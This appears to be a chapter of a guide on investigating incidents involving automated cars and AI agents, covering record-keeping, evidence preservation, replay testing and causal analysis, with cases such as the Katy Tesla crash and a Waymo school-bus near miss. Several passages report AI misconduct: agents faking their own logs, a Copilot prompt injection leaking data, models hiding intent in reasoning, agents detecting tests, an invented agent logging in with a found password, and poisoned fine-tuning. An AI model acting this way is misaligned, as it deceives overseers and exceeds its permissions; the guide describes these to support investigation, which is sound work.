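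The system keeps two kinds of record, as GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* explains. One is a list of time-stamped events, such as the automation switching on or off, the vehicle leaving the conditions it was designed for, or a fallback response when normal driving can't continue. The other is a detailed series of measurements around a trigger such as a collision, covering the vehicle's motion and sensor information. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the group drafting the recording rules agreed in April 2026 to require images from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it. A 2021 British specification recommends a window of 30 seconds on either side for incident data.

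The event list is an advance because it doesn't depend on a crash. An investigator could learn that a vehicle had left its design conditions ten times in the week before a collision. Near misses are still recorded poorly. If nothing triggers the detailed recording, a car that drives past a school bus might leave only an entry showing that the automation was on, and no record of how the software classified the bus.

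In February 2026 the drafting group had also not settled whether the storage must resist fire, and it postponed decisions on event data recorders for automated vehicles until it had studied how the two systems overlap, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026). Sending a copy to the manufacturer would protect the data from fire, but an investigator would then depend on the company under investigation to provide it.

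*Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), from the car-parts suppliers' association CLEPA, warns that storing non-essential data would needlessly raise cloud storage bills. That is a fair objection to keeping continuous video from every camera, but it applies much less to a list of events, which takes up very little space.

### The ethical black box

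Most robots have no equivalent of even Part 563. The roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka argued in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017) that every robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor readings and the robot's internal state. They called it ethical because they thought nobody could establish responsibility for an accident without it.

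In *Robot Accident Investigation* (2021), Winfield, Winkle and colleagues developed the idea with an invented accident. A neighbour finds an elderly woman collapsed at home and her care robot, which should have called for help, wandering around the room. The researchers planned mock investigations of such accidents, with volunteers playing the victim, witnesses and investigators.

The example works well because several faults would look the same to the neighbour. The robot may have failed to detect the fall, detected it but lost its internet connection, or knocked the woman over itself. Investigators would need an internal record to tell which had happened. A mock accident can show them which data they lack before anyone gets hurt, though it can't prove that a recorder would survive a real accident.

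The idea appears in technical standards but is not a general legal duty. IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard from 2021, defines levels of transparency for autonomous systems and includes accident investigators among the groups that need it. In 2022 Winfield and colleagues published a draft open standard, also voluntary, for an ethical black box in social robots and invited comments.

Cars have a separate voluntary standard, IEEE 1616.1, for storing data from automated driving. A technical group from IEEE, the engineering body behind both standards, asked NHTSA to add the standard to Part 563. The group warned that outsiders could plug into a car's diagnostic port after a crash and delete or copy the data, and said the standard's encrypted keys would prevent this. NHTSA went ahead with its delay and did not add it.

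### Three kinds of evidence about an AI agent

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) is the most detailed proposal for AI agents, and it describes three kinds of cause. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, including its training and standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information the agent encountered. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting, though the term doesn't imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

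They also divide the evidence into three categories, and separate what belongs in a first report from what companies should keep for investigators.

| Evidence | Causes it can reveal | In the first report | Held for investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | All three kinds, such as a hidden instruction in an email that the agent then followed | Redacted extracts, such as tool results without personal data | Complete inputs and outputs of every model and component, with times and identifiers |
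| System documentation and access | Mainly system factors, such as a faulty update; access to the system helps test all three | Exact model and system version, non-sensitive settings, links to published documents | Training details, change logs, surrounding code, and access to the same version |
| Tool information | Contextual factors, such as a tool that failed or gave the agent too much access | Each tool's name, version, abilities and access requirements | Calls made, data returned, errors, how the agent got access, and the tool's state before and after |

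A security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows why investigators need more than the first report. In 2025 researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the public notices did not explain why the assistant had obeyed. It may have mistaken the hidden text for a user's request, or identified the text as suspicious and complied anyway. Ezell and colleagues say that investigators would need the activity logs, the model's written reasoning, and records of how Microsoft's defences had changed to choose between these explanations.

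Some causes of failure do not appear in the log of a single conversation. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company later said that several training changes had each looked beneficial but might have caused the problem in combination. An investigator could read thousands of flattering replies without discovering this, and would need a log of the training changes.

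Tool information is the easiest category to lose, because it often belongs to someone else. If an agent orders goods from a shop's website, its log may show which buttons it pressed, but only the shop may have a record of what was in the basket beforehand. Screenshots also won't show an agreement that the user accepted in an earlier session. An investigator should therefore contact the tools' owners early.

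Sidhu and colleagues recommend that reporters mark some facts, such as dates, as known, estimated or unknown, so that no one later mistakes an early guess for a finding. They also recommend that logs make tampering detectable. OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own logs during the July break-in, so software outside the agent's control should write the record and copy each step to a place the agent can't reach.

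### The limits of written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and investigators will naturally read it first, but it may leave out what influenced the action. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, even when it was wrong, and gave plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern.

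Later reasoning models also often failed to mention what influenced their answers. In 2025 Anthropic researchers added hints to questions and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint only about a quarter of the time when it used one. Newer models may do better or worse, so an investigator would need results for the model involved.

Training can also make the reasoning less informative. Ezell and colleagues cite research at OpenAI in which penalising a model for thinking about cheating led it to hide its intention. An investigator should therefore ask the developer whether training ever penalised the content of the reasoning. The investigator should also check whether the log contains the full reasoning, because some developers give customers only a summary.

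An agent's written reasoning is better at revealing a bad plan than at ruling one out. If an agent writes that it will skip the tests and then skips them, the text is strong evidence about what happened. But an agent may also skip the tests without writing anything suspicious, and then investigators learn little from the text about why it did so.

### How long to keep the logs

Ezell and colleagues found in May 2025 that Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. OpenAI and Anthropic also offered approved customers zero data retention, under which the developer stores nothing unless the law requires it. Such terms change often and differ between products. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic announced that it would keep consumers' chats for up to five years if they let it train on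 those chats. An investigator needs the terms that applied to the account involved on the day of the event.

Keeping logs for 30 days is often not enough. Ford learned of the Philadelphia crash about a month after it happened. The researchers who traced rogue agents through a public web-security service published their findings in September 2026, about six months after the earliest activity. If the developer had kept logs for only 30 days, it would have lost its records of the earliest activity in April.

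Companies can keep logs for longer when they have to. In May 2025, a judge in a copyright case brought by the New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that the order overrode its users' privacy choices. It said the order did not affect customers with zero-retention agreements. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended that September.

A hospital or law firm may have good reasons to want zero retention. Ezell and colleagues suggest that strict rules on who qualifies for it could reduce some incidents, such as misuse, but those rules would do little to prevent mistakes by an honest customer's agent. A better remedy is for the customer to keep its own logs, since a zero-retention contract limits only what the developer stores. The customer may still lack the agent's full reasoning and the results of the developer's safety filters,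 so it should ask for these before signing.

Keeping everything for years would create a different danger, because thieves could exploit stored emails and medical questions. Removing names helps only partly, since research cited by Sidhu and colleagues shows that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information from anonymised data. A sensible compromise is to delete the content after some months but keep a bare list of times, versions and actions for longer. Ezell and colleagues also want companies to keep full logs for longer where agents handle money or use people's accounts.

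### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it once it is in use. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the developer, to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers.

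These duties would have helped in several of the cases above, but they have large gaps. Like the reporting duty in Article 73, they cover only high-risk systems, so they do not apply yet and may never cover many agents. Article 12 specifies what the records must contain only for systems that identify people remotely by features such as their faces. The developer of an agent that screens job applicants might record the time and result of each decision, leave out the reasoning, and argue that it had complied.

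A company also has to keep only the logs under its control, so a developer and a deployer may each hold part of the record, while the owner of an outside tool has no duty to keep any. Other laws, especially on data protection, can override the six-month minimum. But providers must keep the system's technical documentation for ten years, so an investigator who arrives in the second year may find full documentation of the system's intended operation after the logs have been deleted.

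Signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to keep, for at least five years, the information they gather about serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models. This helps only once someone has recognised the incident, and the original logs may have been deleted by then.

### A specimen record schedule

The schedule below is for the invented wholesaler whose agent checks invoices and can read company email. The retention periods are suggestions, and data protection law may require shorter ones.

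| Record | Contents | Who keeps it | For how long | In the first report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run list | Start and end times, and who or what started each run | Wholesaler | 3 years | Yes |
| Inputs | Instructions, emails and files read, tool results | Wholesaler | 6 months | Redacted extracts |
| Written reasoning | The full text | Developer | 6 months | No |
| Actions | Every tool call, including failures, and the account used, but no passwords | Wholesaler | 3 years | Yes, without personal data |
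| Messages to people | Alerts, requests for approval, and replies | Wholesaler | 3 years | Yes, without personal data |
| Versions and permissions | Model version, settings, standing instructions and tool access, with the date of every change | Both | 3 years after the agent is retired | Yes, except confidential instructions |
| Working copy | The model and surrounding software, ready to run | Developer | 1 year after last use | No |
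| Tool state | Account contents and settings before and after each change | Wholesaler; suppliers for their own servers | 6 months | Summary only |

All the records use the same clock, and the agent can't edit any of them. Routine deletion stops as soon as anyone suspects an incident.

In the earlier example, the agent found a supplier's password in an old email and used it to log in to the supplier's server. The action record would show the login, and the inputs would show where the password came from. The permissions record would show whether anyone had allowed the agent to use outside servers, and the messages would show whether it had asked for permission. If the supplier complained eight months later, the email and the reasoning would be gone, but the wholesaler could still confirm the login and search for similar ones.

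Storage would cost very little. If the agent checks 2,000 invoices a day, and each check produces about 200 kilobytes of text and a one-megabyte scan, six months of records would come to roughly 430 gigabytes. Storing them would cost about $9 a month at a typical cloud price of two cents per gigabyte. The wholesaler would probably spend far more on protecting an archive containing its suppliers' emails.

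## Preserving evidence and reconstructing the event

Even a system that keeps good records can lose them within hours of an incident. A scheduled job may delete old logs, an automatic update may replace the software, or an engineer trying to help may restart the machine. Investigators therefore secure the evidence before forming any view of what went wrong.

### The first day

After the invented wholesaler's agent logs in to a supplier's server with a password it found, the wholesaler, the supplier and the model's developer each hold part of the evidence. The investigator has four jobs on the first day:

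1. Send all three organisations a preservation notice. It identifies the event, the accounts and the records to keep, and asks for a written reply within 24 hours. It should reach back further than seems necessary, perhaps a month before the login, because nobody yet knows when the trouble started.
2. Freeze updates and deletion. Each organisation suspends automatic deletion, including backups that overwrite themselves, and stops changing the copy of the agent that logged in.
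3. Copy the records and calculate a hash of each copy. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file's contents. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different hash.
4. Start a custody record, with an entry each time someone takes, copies, opens or hands over a piece of evidence.

The custody record for one file might begin like this:

| Time | What happened | Who did it | Start of hash |
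|---|---|---|---|
| 09:40 | Exported the agent's action record for 1 April to 14 May | Wholesaler's IT manager, with the investigator watching | 7c1e90 |
| 09:55 | Recalculated the hash on a separate laptop; it matched | Investigator | 7c1e90 |
| 10:10 | Emailed the full hash to the supplier and the developer | Investigator | 7c1e90 |
| 14:30 | Made a working copy and locked the original in a safe | Investigator | 7c1e90 |

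The 10:10 entry costs nothing and protects everyone. If anyone later swaps the file, including the investigator, the other organisations can prove it.

A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed since someone calculated the hash, but not that the file was accurate or complete at that point. If an agent has faked part of its own log, as OpenAI's agents did in July, a hash calculated afterwards will still match. The best protection is a second source that would have been harder for the agent to edit, such as the supplier's own list of logins.

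Investigators may also have to block a damaged car's wireless connection before they restore power, so that the car can't download an update or overwrite its stored data.

A private investigator's notice to preserve evidence has no legal force by itself. But American courts can penalise a company that destroys evidence when it should have expected a lawsuit, and a dated letter makes it hard for the company to claim it didn't expect one. Injured people can sometimes get a court order to preserve evidence. After an electrician died at Tesla's Austin factory in August 2024, his family sued, and a judge barred the company from destroying or altering evidence, including surveillance video and an electrical panel, according to KVUE's *Tesla ordered to preserve evidence following wrongful death lawsuit*. An investigator without statutory powers therefore has a reason to contact victims' lawyers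 early, even though the lawyers have different aims.

### Fixing a fault without destroying the evidence

Keeping a system unchanged as evidence can conflict with preventing it from causing more harm. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, the reporting rule for high-risk systems, requires a provider that has reported a serious incident to investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. But the provider must first inform the competent authorities if its investigation would alter the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes (European Commission, *Article 73*).

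The provider has to inform the authorities before changing the system but doesn't need their permission, so it could make the change minutes after emailing them. The paragraph also doesn't require the provider to keep the old version, so the evidence is preserved only if the provider makes a copy anyway or an official reads the email quickly and asks for one.

Read literally, the rule covers only changes made as part of an investigation, so a company could argue that it does not cover an urgent repair. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets the rule more broadly, as requiring notice of any change that could harm the assessment, such as updating software, changing configurations, switching off monitoring tools or modifying log files.

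The draft also gives providers at most 24 hours to respond to the authorities. A deployer must tell the provider about a serious incident within 24 hours, and takes on the provider's duties if the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours. A small business could therefore become responsible for preserving a system it doesn't understand. Driverless cars fall outside Article 73 because the EU regulates motor vehicles under separate laws.

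A company can usually repair the system and preserve the evidence if it works in this order:

1. Contain the danger with the smallest change that works. Pausing the agent or cancelling its passwords will often be enough, and leaves the software as it was. If people are in immediate danger, nothing else should come first.
2. Copy the model, settings, logs and connected data, and hash the copies. Some systems can save the contents of memory when they pause, whereas a shutdown would erase them.
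3. Tell the authority what will change, when and why. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, so this need not take long.
4. Install the repair as a new version, and keep the old one in isolation, ready to run.
5. List every difference between the two versions.

The order is hardest to follow when a fault affects a whole fleet on the road, since every hour of delay exposes more people. In that case, the company can keep the master copy of the software, set aside the vehicles involved in the incident and repair the rest immediately. It needs to copy any logs that exist only on the other vehicles before the update overwrites them.

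### What disappears first

In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) rank the evidence about an AI system by how quickly it disappears. They adapted the idea from RFC 3227, an internet guideline under which investigators copy a computer's memory before its disks. They recommend that investigators first collect the shortest-lived evidence they can reach, even if other evidence might be more valuable.

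| Rank | Evidence | Can an investigator get it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Memory of the chips running the model | Rarely; the next request may overwrite it |
| 2 | The context window: everything the model had in front of it when it responded | Only if the system logged or intercepted it |
| 3 | Network traffic and tool calls in transit | Only if someone was already capturing them |
| 4 | Memory of the host computer and the software running the agent | In principle, but tools for interpreting it are poor |
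| 5 | Logs of requests and responses | Usually, if logging was on |
| 6 | The retrieval store: documents the system searches for material | Yes, but its contents keep changing |
| 7 | Saved records of the agent's actions, and its long-term memory | Yes, if the software kept them |
| 8 | Model weights and earlier saved versions | Easily for whoever holds them, otherwise not |
| 9 | Training data and the history of how the developer built the model | Usually only with the developer's help |

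An outside investigator who arrives the next day will seldom get anything from the first four rows unless someone set up the recording beforehand. The order of the remaining rows is only a guide. If staff edit a retrieval store every hour and the logs last 30 days, for example, the store should come first. Investigators would do better to ask each organisation for its actual deletion dates and work from those.

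Dehghantanha and Homayoun observe that the injured party often has the least access to the evidence that best explains an incident. Training data lasts longest and may show why a model tends to behave as it does, but it usually stays with the developer, so a customer with complete logs of an agent's actions may still be unable to find out why it took them.

### One failure, three investigators

The conclusions an investigator can reach depend on their access to the system. White-box access covers the model's weights and training records, grey-box access covers logs, settings and the retrieval store, and black-box access covers only behaviour visible from outside.

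The levels of access don't correspond to particular professions. A regulator with legal powers might get white-box access, and many investigators will have a mixture, such as the weights without the training data.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun use an invented case to show the difference. A financial advice firm uses an assistant that runs on another company's model. The assistant can search documents, read customers' histories and carry out transactions, subject to automatic policy checks. Over several weeks it steers clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. Someone may have poisoned the data used for the model's fine-tuning (extra training for a particular purpose), corrupted a document in the retrieval store, or hidden instructions in text that the assistant read. A model update or weak controls on transactions could also explain what happened.

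| Investigator | Access | What they can conclude | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's developer | White-box | Poisoned fine-tuning examples led to the steering | High |
| Advice firm | Grey-box | The suspect document alone doesn't reproduce the behaviour, and the policy checks ran as configured | Medium |
| Regulator | Black-box | The harmful behaviour is systematic, but its source could be the model or the inputs | Low |

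The regulator had only transcripts and a reported version name, and later learned that the developer had updated the model, so it had to test a surrogate, a substitute that imitates the original. A surrogate might match the original in ordinary conversations and still differ in the rare behaviour that caused the harm.

In the final report, the firm grades its confidence in each claim separately instead of giving one overall level. Other investigators should do the same, because a reader can then accept that the harm happened while doubting the explanation.

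The grades call for some caution. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that methods for tracing behaviour to training examples are often approximate in large models and hard for others to reproduce. The developer also has a stake in the answer, because it may look like a victim if the cause was poisoned data, but not if it was a careless update. An outsider should repeat the analysis before accepting a grade of "high". The firm found only that the checks ran as configured. An unauthorised transaction still went through, so the configuration may have been the weakness.

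Nobody has yet tested the framework on a body of real cases, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun call their workflow "a first scaffold, not a validated standard". The invented case illustrates the grades, but it can't show how often a high-confidence finding would be right.

### Tying behaviour to a version

The regulator in the example can't establish that the model it studied was the one that caused the harm. A version name isn't enough to identify the model, because a developer can update a model without announcing it or send requests to different models under one product name.

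Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose model-version attestation, a verifiable, time-stamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact model, settings, retrieval store and surrounding software that produced it. They don't specify a mechanism, but one possibility is a signed receipt. With each response, the developer's system would send the time and hashes of the model and settings, and the customer would store these with its own logs. After an incident, an investigator could hash the preserved model and check whether the result matched the receipt.

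A dishonest or badly configured server could still sign the hash of one model while running another. Hardware that independently measures the software it runs would reduce that risk. Attestation is useful only if a copy of the model is preserved, because a hash can identify a model but can't be used to recreate it. The AI Act's logging rules are a step towards attestation but don't define it. Until developers offer attestation, investigators can at least ask for a signed statement of the model's version and settings, along with the deployment records that support it.

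### Replay

If the right version was preserved, an investigator can try replaying the recorded inputs. The settings, the retrieval store, the state of outside tools and the random seed (a number that determines the model's random choices) can also affect the result, so they must match too. If the agent read a web page in May and the page's owner rewrote it in June, a replay in July may test a different situation.

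A rare behaviour may also fail to appear by chance. If it occurs with probability p on each run, the probability of never seeing it in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The probability of seeing it at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

An investigator needs 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs. The chance of missing it in all n runs is 0.99^n, which first falls below 0.05 at n = 299.

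| How often the behaviour occurs | Chance of seeing it in 20 runs | Runs for a 95% chance | Runs for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run in 10 | 88% | 29 | 44 |
| 1 run in 100 | 18% | 299 | 459 |
| 1 run in 1,000 | 2% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The formula assumes that the probability is the same on every run, the runs are independent and someone recognises the behaviour whenever it appears. If the developer switches off the model's randomness, all 299 runs may be identical. The probability may also change if the agent notices that it is in a test. Trajectory Labs' agents worked out that they were using a copy of Epoch AI's website, and agents in a replay on copied websites could do the same. An automatic check that searches only for the stolen password would miss an agent that got into the server another way.

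The investigator doesn't know p, so it is often more useful to work out which rates the results rule out. With 95% confidence, twenty clean runs rule out only rates above about 14%, while 299 rule out rates above 1%. The wholesaler's agent handles 2,000 invoices a day, so it would misbehave 20 times a day at a rate of 1%, and about once every five days even at a rate of one in 10,000.

Failing to reproduce an event doesn't prove that the event never happened, that the customer caused it, that the log is false or that an update has fixed the fault. A successful replay shows that the system can behave this way under the replay's conditions, but something else may have triggered the behaviour in the original event.

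Investigators can use far fewer runs if they start each replay just before the critical step, but only if someone preserved all the input the agent had at that point. Suppose the wholesaler's agent opens the old email in 5% of runs and uses the password in 20% of those. The overall rate is 1%, so investigators would need 299 full replays for a 95% chance of seeing the login at least once. If they started with the email already open, they would need only 14. The shorter test can't show how often the agent opens the email, so the report should state where each replay began.

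Engineers can replay a driverless car's decisions by feeding recorded camera images to its driving software. But if the software brakes earlier in the replay than it did on the road, the remaining images no longer match the car's position. Engineers then need a simulation, which relies on assumptions about how other road users would have reacted.

### Records against testimony in Katy

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 ran off a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph and hit a house, killing Martha Avila, 76, who was inside. The car had Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system that the driver must supervise.

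The driver told first responders that the car had been driving itself while he made deliveries and that he passed out before the crash, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Records claim Katy Tesla crash suspect overrode 'self-driving' mode before fatal incident*. Reuters reported that he also said he had changed the music on the touchscreen.

Three days after the crash, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, wrote on X that the driver "manually overrode self-driving" by pressing the accelerator to 100%. He added that the car reached 73 mph and that the pedal was still down after the impact. Bloomberg News' *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas* (2026) reproduces the post. TTNews, a transport trade outlet, noted that Elluswamy gave no evidence.

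The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) gave the board's preliminary finding on 15 July. The driver had engaged Full Self-Driving, but data from the car indicated that he overrode it before the crash by pressing the accelerator pedal to 100%. This supports both the driver's claim that he had turned the system on and Tesla's claim about the pedal.

News reports often went further. Bloomberg News reported that Elluswamy said the system wasn't engaged, although the post said that the driver had overridden it. The headline of *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room* (Condon, 2026) said that a human was steering. Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026) said that the acceleration had disabled the system. The NTSB's preliminary text doesn't say who was steering or whether the system switched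 off.

Electrek's *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter in Katy crash* reports that a Tesla driver who presses the accelerator takes over the speed but leaves the software steering. According to court records, the software signalled left and started to turn, the accelerator went down, and the steering wheel then turned right, towards the cul-de-sac where Avila lived. If the car recorded the force of the driver's hands on the wheel, that record might show whether the driver or the software turned it.

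The pedal reading also doesn't show why the driver pressed the accelerator. He may have meant to speed up, mistaken it for the brake or lost consciousness with his foot on the pedal. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter on 1 July, and by mid-July he had not entered a plea, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026). Investigators found no mechanical failure or stuck pedal, and medical tests found no seizure, stroke, heart attack, alcohol or drugs. The medical results make a blackout less likely but may not rule out a brief faint.

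Prosecutors also found earlier searches on his phone, including "Tesla fsd too timid". The searches suggest he wanted the system to drive more assertively, but they don't show that he wanted to drive at 73 mph in a cul-de-sac. According to Electrek, he probably panicked and pressed the wrong pedal.

The timing of the press could help to separate these explanations, but the published descriptions differ. FOX 26 Houston reports that the pedal reached 100% within six seconds, while Electrek reports that it stayed on the floor for about six seconds. A driver who thought he was braking would be more likely to stamp on the pedal than to press it gradually. The raw readings should show whether the press was sudden or gradual.

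### Who read the car's data

The NTSB's preliminary report describes the data as "recovered from the vehicle" but doesn't identify who extracted or decoded it. The driver had agreed to a download, and both Tesla and the Harris County Sheriff's Office are parties to the investigation. Tesla quoted a speed two days before the NTSB opened its case, so the company probably had its own copy, which the car may have sent.

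Engadget noted that the NTSB's findings matched Tesla's claim. How much reassurance this offers depends on who did the decoding. If Tesla's software converted the raw signals into "100%" for both of them, they would share any error in the conversion. There is no sign of such an error, and investigators could check for one in several ways:

- Hash the raw data before anyone decodes it, then have two teams decode it separately and compare the results with Tesla's copy.
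- Read the event data recorder. The Next Web (2026) reported that NHTSA's special crash investigation would do this independently. Federal rules require carmakers to ensure that a reading tool is commercially available, so investigators need not rely on Tesla's staff to extract the data. However, the required five-second record could miss the start of a six-second press.
- Take an identical car with the same software, press the pedal to known positions and see what the car records.
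- Measure the speed from security video. At 73 mph a car travels about 107 feet a second, or 3.6 feet between frames at 30 frames a second. If it covers a measured 60 feet in 17 frames, its speed was about 72 mph, and a miscount of one frame would change the answer by less than 5 mph. Video of the street can't show the pedal.

Avila's family is suing Tesla, and the family's lawyers want the "collision snapshot data" so that they can reach their own conclusion. They have a strong incentive to look for mistakes in Tesla's account, so that account would be considerably stronger if they examined the raw data and found none.

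Sometimes someone other than the manufacturer holds the data. According to *Hans Von Ohain Killed in Crash By Driving Drunk, Argues Tesla*, Tesla said in a lawsuit over another fatal Model 3 crash that the Colorado State Patrol had given the event data recorder to the other side's lawyers and expert in July 2022. Tesla said it could not inspect the recorder until September 2025. If the police had copied the data at the start and given both sides the same hashed file, neither would have had to wait for the other.

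## Working out why it happened

An investigator with a reliable timeline knows the order of events but not which of them mattered. To get from the timeline to causes, an investigator can take four steps:

1. List every condition without which the event would not have happened, including absences such as a warning that never sounded.
2. Test each condition against the evidence, asking whether the event would still have happened without it.
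3. Ask why each remaining condition was present, then ask the same about each answer.
4. Stop when the answers reach something nobody could reasonably have changed, or when the evidence runs out, and state which it was.

In the invented example, the wholesaler's agent logged in to a supplier's server with a password from an old email. The login depended on at least five conditions: the supplier had emailed a password, nobody had changed it since, the wholesaler let the agent read old email, the agent could connect to outside servers, and it chose to use the password. Only the last condition is about the model's behaviour, and the other four are easier to change.

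The test in step 2 can fail when two faults were each enough to cause the event. Removing either one alone would not have prevented the event, so the test wrongly rules out both. Investigators should also try removing suspected conditions in pairs.

Investigators who stop at the last error usually recommend a weak remedy, such as retraining the person or patching the software that made it. A patch does not fix whatever let the fault through testing.

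Suppose a fleet's cars refer 500 school bus encounters a week to remote staff, who wrongly clear the car to go in 1% of them. Five cars a week then drive past a loading bus. If retraining halves the errors, two or three cars a week still drive past. If the company instead makes each car stay put whenever its cameras detect an extended stop arm, and the cameras miss 2% of stop arms, the number falls to one car every ten weeks. That figure assumes the two kinds of error are independent. Remote staff look through the car's cameras, so the same glare could cause both errors, and the real benefit would be smaller.

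### Two established methods

The psychologists Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) for American military aviation. It builds on the idea that accidents happen when weaknesses at several levels of an organisation line up. An analyst starts at the bottom level and works up:

1. Unsafe acts: mistakes of skill, judgement or perception, and deliberate rule-breaking.
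2. Preconditions for those acts, such as fatigue, a confusing display or poor communication.
3. Unsafe supervision, such as inadequate training or a known problem that a manager tolerated.
4. Organisational influences, such as budgets, staffing and culture.

The analyst assigns each finding to a category within its level. Ideally, two analysts do this separately and compare results. Because the categories are fixed, analysts can look for patterns across hundreds of accidents. But HFACS mainly sorts causes that an investigation has already found. It also begins with a person's unsafe act, so it is an awkward fit when software made the decision.

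Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats accidents as failures of control. A thermostat next to a draughty window will overheat a house even though every part of it works as designed, because it gets misleading feedback about the other rooms. Her method, Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST), has five steps:

1. Define the system, the loss and the safety limits that should have prevented it, and describe the events without blaming anyone.
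2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what controls each part, which instructions go down and what feedback comes back.
3. For each part, work out how it contributed and why its action seemed right given the information it had.
4. Look for weaknesses across the whole structure, such as commercial pressure or a change nobody reviewed.
5. Recommend improvements, and assign someone to check that they work.

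CAST is usually the better starting point for an autonomous system because it puts software, remote staff, managers and regulators in the same diagram. However, it takes longer and requires access to people at every level, and two analysts may draw the system's boundary in different places.

### The school bus in Austin

The Austin near miss of 12 January 2026 is a good test of these methods because an obvious human error came just before the car moved. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, a westbound school bus stopped in the right lane of an undivided road to pick up students at about 7:55 a.m., in clear, dry weather. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out.

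The empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car drove past in the lane to its right, and then an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car moved off and passed the bus, and so did the car behind it. Six vehicles passed in all, and nobody was hurt.

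| Link in the chain | Status | Evidence still needed |
|---|---|---|
| The bus was loading with its signals on | Established | None |
| The car stopped and sent the prompt | Established | How the software had classified the bus, and how confidently |
| The remote agent replied "No" | Established | The images on the agent's screen, with times |
| The agent misjudged what was on the screen | Inference | The agent's own account; records of similar prompts |
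| The reply made the car move | Inference | The software's planning log; replays with other replies |
| No safeguard in the car overrode the reply | Inference | The rules for checking replies against the car's sensors |
| Waymo's testing missed this combination | Inference | Tests in which the remote agent gave a wrong answer |

The preliminary report gives only the order of events, so it does not establish the fifth link. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, treats the link as established, stating that the car passed the bus "after relying on incorrect information". The senator's staff are probably right that the car relied on it.

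An older defect could also have made the car move. Before Waymo's November fix, the software sometimes wrongly classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way. If the fix was incomplete, this car might have moved regardless of the agent's reply.

Investigators could test this by replaying the encounter with the reply changed to "Yes", and again with no reply. If the car leaves only after a "No", the reply caused it to leave. If it leaves every time, a correct answer would not have kept it there.

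Other events could also help investigators work out the cause. In its recall filing with NHTSA, Waymo linked 12 citations from September to November 2025 to the older defect, and its explanation of them does not involve remote staff. The NTSB is also examining an event on 14 January in which a Waymo car passed a school bus, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the agency has added one from 25 March. If the cars in those events moved without a wrong answer from remote staff, retraining the staff would not have prevented the events.

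#### Why the agent may have said "No"

The prompt combined two questions, so "No" could have meant that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off. A passing car may have blocked the view, the image may have been out of date, or the agent may have seen other cars driving past and assumed that the bus wasn't loading. The agent may also have pressed the wrong button.

Markey's staff asked whether the agent had a US driver's licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. A letter from Waymo, published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), makes both explanations less likely. Waymo requires its remote agents to hold a licence, and only those in the Philippines may hold a foreign one. In any case, the agent had to say what was in front of the car, not what the law required. Waymo put the typical one-way delay from its US centres at about 150 milliseconds, which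 is short compared with the seconds an agent takes to answer. But it gave no worst-case figure, so investigators still need the actual delay.

#### Why the car may have accepted it

Waymo told Markey that its cars can reject remote advice, and that it checks every software release to make sure they refuse unsafe path suggestions. A car can check a suggested path for obstacles, but it is harder for it to check a "No" about something its software was unsure of.

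However, the letter explains that a car may request help even when it could confidently proceed without it. The software's confidence before it received the reply is therefore one of the most useful missing facts. If it was already confident that the stop arms were out, investigators should ask why a remote answer could override that. If it wasn't, they should ask why it had trouble with flashing lights on a clear morning.

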